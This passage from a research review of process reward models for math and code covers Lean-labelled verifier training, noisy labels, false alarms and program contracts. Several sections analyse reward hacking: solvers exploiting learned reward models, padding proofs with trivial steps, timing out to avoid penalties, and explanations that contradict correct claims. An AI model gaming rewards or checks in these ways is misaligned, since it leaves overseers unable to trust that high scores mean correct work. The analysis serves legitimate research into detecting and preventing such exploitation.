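Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues came closer to a controlled comparison with human labels. They trained Qwen3 models to read a theorem and its English proof, write out their reasoning, label every step and give an overall verdict. The model wrote eight responses for each proof, and training reinforced those with above-average reward for the group.

Let $R_c$ be the share of correct steps that the verifier labels correct, and $R_i$ the share of incorrect steps that it labels incorrect. If a proof has no steps of one kind, that share counts as 1. The reward combines a score for the steps with a bonus for the right verdict:

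$$r = 0.7\,R_{\text{step}} + 0.3 \cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{verdict is right}]$$

For a proof with an error, $R_{\text{step}} = R_c R_i$. For a correct proof, $R_{\text{step}}$ is 1 if the verifier accepts every step and 0 otherwise.

In the paper's example, a proof has six steps, and its labels mark steps 5 and 6 incorrect. A verifier that flags only step 6 labels all four correct steps properly, so $R_c = 1$, but finds only one of the two incorrect steps, so $R_i = 0.5$. Its verdict that the proof is incorrect is right, so the reward is $0.7 \times 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.65$. The reward would be 1 for flagging both incorrect steps, 0.3 for flagging all six steps, and 0 for accepting the whole proof.

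Under this rule, a verifier that flags one step of a correct 14-step proof loses the whole reward, because its verdict must then be "incorrect". The rule also makes wrong labels harmful, because when they mark a sound proof incorrect, a verifier gets 0 for rightly accepting it and 1 for repeating the false alarm.

### Lean labels against PRM800K

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues trained one 4-billion-parameter model on LeanPRM and another on PRM800K, with the same recipe and 500 updates each. They tested both on five benchmarks, including Hard2Verify, which contains difficult open-ended proofs, and PRMBench, which targets specific weaknesses of process reward models.

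| Benchmark | Measure | Untrained | PRM800K | LeanPRM | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeanPRM-Bench | Proofs with every label right | 48.2 | 60.3 | 74.7 | 80.3 |
| Hard2Verify | Balanced accuracy | 37.1 | 63.1 | 72.8 | 81.0 |
| IMO-GradingBench | Balanced accuracy | 53.8 | 57.0 | 66.4 | 81.8 |
| PRMBench | First errors found | 42.5 | 43.3 | 47.4 | 47.6 |
| ProcessBench | F1 | 74.3 | 83.0 | 74.9 | 84.5 |

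The verifier trained on LeanPRM won on four of the five benchmarks. Its largest lead, 14.4 points, was on LeanPRM-Bench, which comes from the same pipeline and Claude models as the verifier's training data. The leads of 9.7 points on Hard2Verify and 9.4 on IMO-GradingBench are better evidence that it learned to check proofs in general.

On ProcessBench, it trailed by 8.1 points and barely improved on the untrained model. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues point out that PRM800K contains short solutions like those in ProcessBench. They think most of the gap comes from LeanPRM's stricter standard for justification, which would make their verifier flag steps too early. Across three successive checkpoints of a longer training run, the number of flags before the human-marked error rose from 158 to 236 to 379.

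Mislabelled training data could also produce these early flags. The update counts suggest that the last two checkpoints trained on the pool before the researchers removed the four formalisation classes from it. At that point, more than half of the flagged steps were probably sound, and a verifier trained on those labels would learn to reject sound steps whichever standard of justification it followed. Reading a sample of the 379 early flags would show which explanation is right.

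With 64 proofs per update, the equal budget of 500 updates covers the LeanPRM training set about three times but less than half of PRM800K. However, the PRM800K verifier had nearly stopped improving on its own validation data, so more training would probably not have closed the gap.

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't run an important control, which would be to train a verifier on the same proofs with labels from a model judge. LeanPRM differs from PRM800K in its material as well as its labels, so the advantage on Hard2Verify could come largely from practice on proofs. They did rule out general mathematical practice as the cause, since a model trained to solve 19,200 problems scored no better as a verifier than the untrained model.

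A further control would train the reward model by rewarding only its verdict on the whole proof. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a reward model trained this way, which still labels every step. If a version trained only on LeanPRM's verdicts did nearly as well, most of the benefit would come from knowing which proofs are sound, and less from knowing where the first error is.

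Larger verifiers gained less outside LeanPRM's own benchmark. An 8-billion-parameter model improved from 52.4 to 66.7 on Hard2Verify and from 58.4 to 67.2 on IMO-GradingBench, but barely changed on PRMBench (47.6 to 48.0) and ProcessBench (79.5 to 79.3).

### Choosing among olympiad proofs

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues also tested best-of-N selection on IMO-GradingBench, which has about 33 proofs for each of 30 problems. This method runs the verifier on N proofs of the same problem and picks one at random from those the verifier accepts. With N = 16, the chosen proof was correct 35.9% of the time with the LeanPRM verifier, 33.2% with the PRM800K verifier, and 32.4% with random choice. The PRM800K verifier accepted about 79% of all proofs, although only 30% were correct, so its choices were close to random.

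A lead of 3.5 points over chance is small for a verifier with a balanced accuracy of 66.4%. If 30% of all proofs are correct, at least 39% of the proofs that such a verifier accepts should be correct. But on some problems, presumably nearly all the proofs are wrong or nearly all are right, so no verifier can beat chance by much. A verifier can also raise its balanced accuracy by rejecting proofs of hard problems and accepting proofs of easy ones, which doesn't help it choose among proofs of the same problem.

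### Learning the checker's habits

The clearest sign that a verifier can learn its checker's labelling patterns comes from the 200 proofs in LeanPRM-Bench. All four commercial models in the LeanPRM study appeared to mislabel the same 26 proofs, but the LeanPRM verifier from the longer training run labelled eight of those exactly as the benchmark does.

Two of the eight are proofs with doubtful labels. The verifier and the labels both flag step 5 of the proof about 1,985 numbers and the last line of the unfinished 19-step proof, although these steps seem sound. The verifier therefore gained accuracy on the benchmark by matching labels that are probably wrong. Without an audit of the other six, it is unclear how many show real skill.

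A verifier trained on Lean's verdicts also doesn't gain Lean's abilities. One benchmark proof relies on an algebraic identity with a wrong coefficient, which Lean rejects by expanding both sides. All four commercial models and the PRM800K verifier flagged the error, but the LeanPRM verifier from the longer run accepted every step.

### Training on noisy labels

To measure how much wrong labels harm a PRM, one could take accurate labels, flip a known share of them and retrain. Gao, Kamoi, Lafuente-Mercado and their colleagues report no such experiment. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) analyses the case mathematically for labels that flip at random with probability $\eta$. Let $q$ be the true probability that a step is correct, given what the model can see of it. The mean squared size of the training update for that step is then proportional to

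$$(1-4\eta)\,q(1-q) + \eta.$$

For a step that is almost certainly correct, with $q = 0.99$, this is about 0.01 without noise and 0.11 with 10% noise. By this measure, the noise makes training updates for such a step more than ten times as large, and nearly all of the increase is noise. For an ambiguous step with $q = 0.5$, the value is 0.25 in both cases, so random errors mainly harm training on steps that should be easy.

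With enough data, randomly flipping less than half of the labels wouldn't change which steps score highest. The model would learn the score $(1-2\eta)q + \eta$, where $\eta$ is the flip rate and $q$ is the probability that the step is sound, and this score still rises with $q$. Errors from a checker are worse because they follow patterns. Suppose Lean rejects 60% of sound steps that cite a certain kind of theorem but accepts 50% of a certain kind of wrong step. A model that could recognise both kinds would learn to score the sound steps at 0.4 and the wrong ones at 0.5, and more data would reinforce this ranking.

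The choice of loss can also determine how much damage noisy labels do. *FreePRM* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives every step the label of the solution's final answer, so all four steps of the faulty cinema solution would count as wrong, including the correct multiplication in step 1. The model divides its probability among "right", "wrong" and a "buffer" for uncertain steps. During training, the buffer sometimes counts as agreement with the label, which reduces the penalty for being uncertain about it. *FreePRM* also gives the last step triple weight, because its correctness is most closely tied to the final answer.

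With the same labels and a fifth of the data, the model's F1 on ProcessBench was 28.5 without these two measures, 34.3 when the buffer counted at random, and 49.1 when the extra weight was added as well. With all the data, F1 reached 53.0, close to the 56.5 of the model trained on PRM800K and far above the 28.9 of the model trained on Math-Shepherd's rollout labels. Small differences mean little, because the results vary unevenly with the amount of data (F1 was only 41.7 with two-fifths of it). But changing only the loss raised F1 by about 20 points, which is a good reason not to judge a source of labels by a single training recipe.

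Most proposed methods for dealing with noisy step labels, such as *SCAN* (2025), are designed for labels made from rollouts. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) corrects labels where a later step repairs a mistake, then refines other labels over several rounds of training. Errors in Lean's labels have a different cause, so correcting them would require checking the mathematics itself again, for example by formalising each rejected step a second time.

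### False alarms add up

Even a low rate of false alarms can cause a reward model to flag many long, correct solutions. If the model wrongly flags each sound step with probability $f$, and its mistakes are independent, a correct solution with $k$ steps gets no flags with probability $(1-f)^k$.

| False alarms per step | 5 steps | 14 steps | 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 87% | 67% |
| 3% | 86% | 65% | 30% |
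| 5% | 77% | 49% | 13% |

LeanPRM's proofs average about 14 steps, and the limit given in its prompt is 40. With a false-flag rate of 3% per step, about one in three correct 14-step proofs would get at least one false flag. For 90% of these proofs to get none, the rate would have to be below 0.8%.

False alarms are unlikely to be independent in practice. A verifier that wrongly rejects an unusual notation may flag every step that uses it, which concentrates the false alarms in fewer solutions. At the same 3% rate, the share of correct 14-step proofs with no flagged step could be from 58% to 97%, depending on how the false alarms cluster. LeanPRM's verifier reads the whole proof before it labels any step, and its training reward penalises even a single false flag on a correct proof, so its false alarms may cluster more than those of a PRM that scores each step separately.

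In best-of-N selection, false alarms favour short solutions. If the verifier wrongly flags 3% of correct steps, a correct five-step solution has a 14% chance of at least one false flag, and a correct 14-step solution has a 35% chance. Writing solutions in small steps, as the LeanPRM prompt requires, creates more chances for a false flag. Merging steps would leave fewer chances but make each step harder to check.

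## Training a model against the learned reward or against the checks themselves

If a checker can label every step of a solution, researchers could use its results directly as rewards for the model that writes the solutions (the solver), without training a reward model. The main reason to train one anyway is that it can score steps written in ordinary language, such as "Without the 37 empty ones, that is 225 sold seats", which neither Python nor Lean can parse.

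The drawback of a learned reward is that the solver can exploit the reward model's mistakes. The solver also learns to avoid whatever the reward model underrates, such as a theorem that often caused false alarms in the training data. A direct check applies its specification exactly, but the specification is usually narrower than the task. A solver rewarded for every Lean step that compiles could fill its proofs with facts such as 1 = 1 and never prove the theorem it was given.

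### Rewards straight from Lean

In *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, Kim and Yun avoid this problem by giving positive rewards only to tactics in successful proofs. Their model attempts each theorem four times. If an attempt succeeds, every tactic in it gets a reward of 1. If it fails, the tactics before the first error get −0.05, and the failing tactic and all later ones get −0.10, so adding trivial facts to a failed proof only adds penalties.

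Kim and Yun then subtract the share of the four attempts that succeeded. If one attempt succeeded, the values are as follows.

| Tactic | Reward | After subtracting 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Any tactic in the successful proof | 1 | 0.75 |
| Before the first error in a failed proof | −0.05 | −0.30 |
| At or after the first error | −0.10 | −0.35 |

They add this value to an ordinary outcome reward, but only at the first token of each tactic, which is usually the keyword that names it.

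The step reward mostly repeats the outcome, since a sound tactic in a failed proof gets nearly the same penalty as the one that failed. It matters most when all four attempts fail, because the outcome reward is then the same for all of them, while the step reward still penalises the failing tactics twice as much as the sound ones.

The table below shows results for STP-Lean, a 7-billion-parameter model that writes Lean proofs. Each score is the share of theorems the model proved in at least one of 64 attempts. MiniF2F contains olympiad-level problems, and ProofNet contains undergraduate mathematics.

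| Reward in training | MiniF2F | ProofNet |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 56.7% | 19.1% |
| Outcome only | 57.9% | 19.0% |
| Tactics only | 56.8% | 17.9% |
| Outcome and tactics | 59.2% | 19.0% |

Adding step rewards to the outcome reward gained 1.3 points on MiniF2F and nothing on ProofNet. With a second model, the gains were 0.4 points on MiniF2F and 0.9 on ProofNet. Most of these scores have a standard deviation of about half a point, so the benefit is small even though Lean's verdicts are exact. Part of the benefit depends on the first-error convention, which penalises sound tactics after the first error as if they had failed. When Kim and Yun removed that penalty, the MiniF2F score fell from 59.2% to 58.2%.

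If Lean needs more than 15 seconds to check a proof, every tactic gets 0, which is better than a penalty of −0.05 or −0.10. A model could therefore in principle reduce its penalties by writing failing proofs that time out. This probably didn't happen on a large scale, because the average proof length stayed stable during training.

Kim and Yun didn't compare their method with a learned PRM, because they knew of no dataset with step labels for Lean proofs. Their own training runs produce such labels, so the comparison would be feasible.

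### Contracts on the parts of a program

*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Bhat, 2026) extends direct checking to tasks that proof assistants can't check, such as customer service. The method, PLVR, leaves the base model's weights unchanged and searches for a program that breaks the task into small operations called primitives. Four of the ten primitives are ordinary code, and each of the other six combines code with a small language model trained for that operation.

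Each primitive has a contract, a set of conditions that its output must satisfy. For example, one primitive puts a list of tasks in order. Its contract requires the output to contain the same tasks as the input and to respect every recorded dependency between them. Another expands terms using a fixed dictionary. Its contract requires the original words to stay in order and every insertion to be a dictionary entry.

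If an output breaks its contract, the record of the run shows which primitive produced it. Bhat also works backwards from the required final output. For example, if the last layer must produce a list of commands, the declared input and output types show which primitives could produce that list and what inputs they need. Those inputs become the required output of the previous layer, and so on back to the original request. Between rounds of search, contract failures and these derived requirements provide training targets for the small models.

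PLVR's search mostly ranks candidate programs by how closely their final output matches the right answer, and it removes candidates that break the contracts. Although Bhat calls the reward "a per-step contract verdict", PLVR is therefore closer to outcome-based search with checks on each step than to reinforcement learning with a separate reward for each step.

Bhat tested PLVR on programming problems and on τ²-Bench, where a model handles service requests under a written policy. With Muse Glimmer 30B as the base model, average accuracy rose from 61.4% to 80.6%. INTELLECT-3, a 106-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning, scored 49.9%. This comparison is weak evidence about the two training methods because Muse Glimmer was already 11.5 points ahead before PLVR. The primitives also add about 57 billion parameters, and Bhat excluded runs that scored exactly zero. The paper's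 table of gains lists 22.7 points for Muse Glimmer, but its accuracy figures imply 19.2.

A more controlled experiment replaced the guided search with random choice among programs whose types fit together. The median program's accuracy was 17.5%, compared with 65.6% with guided search. Both versions kept the contracts, so the result supports guided search but does not show that checking each step helps.

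Bhat argues that PRMs bring back a problem that programmatic rewards had removed. A PRM is a learned verifier that predicts whether a step is correct, so a solver can exploit its mistakes. It also needs step labels for training, whereas code can check a contract directly without labels. This is a good argument when code can check a condition completely, such as whether a list contains the same tasks as before.

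A contract is weaker when it relies on a model's reading of the request. For example, a customer may want to cancel a flight and spend the refund on another one. A small language model records the dependencies between tasks. If it misses that the booking depends on the refund, a plan that books first satisfies the contract. Bhat acknowledges that contracts on learned primitives don't prove that the primitives' outputs are correct.

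Checks can also run while a model works, without any training. In *interwhen* (Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues, 2026), a system from a different research group, a copy of the model periodically extracts facts from the unfinished reasoning, such as the moves made in a maze. Code, Z3 or Lean then checks those facts. If a check fails, the system discards the text written since that point and gives the model feedback. After too many failed corrections, the system returns no solution.

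This raised Qwen3-30B's task completion from 32% to 87% on the telecom part of τ²-Bench. The solver can't gradually learn to exploit the checks because its weights don't change, but the guarantee still depends on the copy extracting the right facts.

### When the reward rises and accuracy doesn't

*Reward Under Attack* (2026) describes a simple test for whether a solver is exploiting a PRM. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on AIME 2024 problems with a PRM's scores as the reward, in separate runs for two PRMs. They tracked the average PRM score and the share of correct final answers, which should rise together if the PRM is a good guide. If only the score rises, the solver is learning to exploit the PRM.

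Gadetsky and colleagues found that accurate labels don't prevent solvers from exploiting a PRM. They trained two PRMs on the solutions in PRM800K, one with the human labels and one without any. For the second, they used an ordinary language model's probabilities for "correct" and "incorrect" after each step, computed over several solutions at once. When they used the PRMs as rewards in reinforcement learning, solvers quickly learned to exploit the one trained on human labels. Solvers exploited the unsupervised one less often and usually less severely. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B ended up 4% more accurate with the unsupervised PRM than with a reward for correct final answers.

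The human-labelled PRM probably failed because PRM800K contains genuine attempts at problems, while a solver trained against the PRM may write text unlike any of them. LeanPRM's data also consists of genuine attempts, so a PRM trained on it could have the same weakness even if every label were right. A checker could make this weakness easier to fix, because researchers could use it to label the exploiting solutions automatically and then retrain the PRM, as long as those solutions came with code or proofs to check.

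The way that training combines step scores also affects what a solver can exploit. Suppose a four-step solution gets 0.9 for each step.

| Solution | Sum of scores | Sum of log scores | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four steps at 0.9 | 3.6 | −0.42 | 0.90 |
| The same, plus ten trivial steps at 0.95 | 13.1 | −0.93 | 0.90 |
| One vague step at 0.95 | 0.95 | −0.05 | 0.95 |

Adding the step scores rewards padding. Adding their logarithms, as in the textbook rule for per-step rewards, favours short answers, and an empty answer would get the maximum total of 0. Using the lowest score, which Gadetsky and colleagues cite from earlier work as a remedy, removes the incentive to pad but still favours vague answers. A separate reward for a correct final answer would help in all three cases, although it can't detect a wrong step that leads to a right answer.

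*A Survey of Process Reward Models* also warns that solvers can exploit PRMs with long but empty steps. It rates outcome reward models as the most resistant to exploitation because they rely on ground truth. That reason applies when an answer is compared directly with a key, but a learned outcome model only predicts the result of that comparison, so a solver can exploit its errors too.

### Correct claims beside a wrong explanation

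Rewarding the code doesn't make the sentence paired with it true, although the pairing seems to combine the coverage of language with the exactness of a check. *Decodable but Not Faithful* (Ananthula and Kumarappan, 2026) studies a related problem in small language models that wrote an explanation of a piece of code, followed by short structured claims about it, such as its running time. During training, a simple classifier also had to predict the checker's verdict from the model's internal state while the model processed the explanation.

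The classifier reached 98.6% accuracy over 12 kinds of claim, against 28.6% without this training, but the explanations were still wrong. For a sorting program, a model correctly gave the running time as $O(n^2)$ in its structured claims, but its explanation described a program that adds up a list in $O(n)$ time. In a follow-up with GPT-2, only about 18% of the explanations the researchers reviewed gave the right running time, although the classifier was perfect. Weighting the classifier's loss 10,000 times as heavily changed nothing, because that loss doesn't depend on which words the model writes.

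The explanations were wrong partly because Ananthula and Kumarappan deliberately trained the models on explanations that didn't match the code. They also tested only whether the explanations agree with the models' claims, not whether they reflect how the models reached those claims. The experiment still shows that a model's internal state can encode a checker's verdict while its written explanation contradicts it.

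They suggest using reinforcement learning to reward the claims the model writes. But in the sorting example, the structured claims were already correct, so the model would get the maximum reward even though its explanation was wrong. Training would also reinforce the false sentence "we write k = 4q + 1" if the Lean line beside it compiled, even though that line proves only that k is odd.

The reward therefore has to depend on the sentence itself. One option is to have a second model translate the sentence into Lean without seeing the original line, and then check the translation. This would catch the claim about k if the translation were faithful, but the solver could learn to exploit the translator's mistakes.

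### Whether step reward models are needed

Feng, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Is PRM Necessary?* that reinforcement learning on final answers may already teach a model to judge steps. They asked DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two reasoning models that they describe as trained without step labels, to find the first error in ProcessBench solutions. The models had average F1 scores of 83.5 and 83.7, while the best trained PRM in the comparison scored 78.3. Feng and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter base model on final answers. Its ability to find errors improved along with the accuracy of its answers, and often improved earlier.

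They found that models judge solutions better when they can solve the problem themselves. Their counts imply that DeepSeek-R1 judged 82% of solutions correctly for problems it could solve and 69% for the others. But problems that are easier to solve are probably also easier to check, so the difference doesn't show that one ability produces the other.

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues got a different result when they trained Qwen3-4B to solve problems with a reward for the final answer. The trained model labelled every step correctly in 48.3% of the LeanPRM-Bench proofs, almost the same as before training, compared with 74.7% with LeanPRM's step labels. Its scores on the other four benchmarks fell slightly, for example from 74.3 to 71.2 on ProcessBench.

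The models' starting points may explain much of the disagreement. Feng and colleagues began with a base model, which may have improved partly by learning to follow the judging instructions. Qwen3-4B could already judge short solutions well, so practice on final answers was less likely to improve it. Another possible reason is that LeanPRM-Bench consists of proofs, where a model has to judge whether an argument is justified and can't just compare a final answer with its own.

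Answer-trained models also have trouble judging their own work. When the models in Feng and colleagues' study rated their own solutions to hard problems, fewer than 10% of the solutions they accepted were right. Even a moderately accurate judge can do this badly when correct solutions are rare. If 3% of solutions are right, and a judge accepts all of those and 30% of the wrong ones, only about 9% of the solutions it accepts will be right. Such a low rate makes the model's approval a poor reward on hard problems, where training could help most.

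Large general models now compete strongly with small PRMs. On the difficult proofs of Hard2Verify, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 86.0 and GPT-5.6 Sol 85.5 without special training for the test, while the LeanPRM verifier scored 72.8. It is unclear whether the commercial models were trained with step labels, so these scores don't show whether training on final answers alone is enough. A dedicated 4-billion-parameter verifier is still attractive for reinforcement learning, which may need millions of judgments, because each judgment costs much less.
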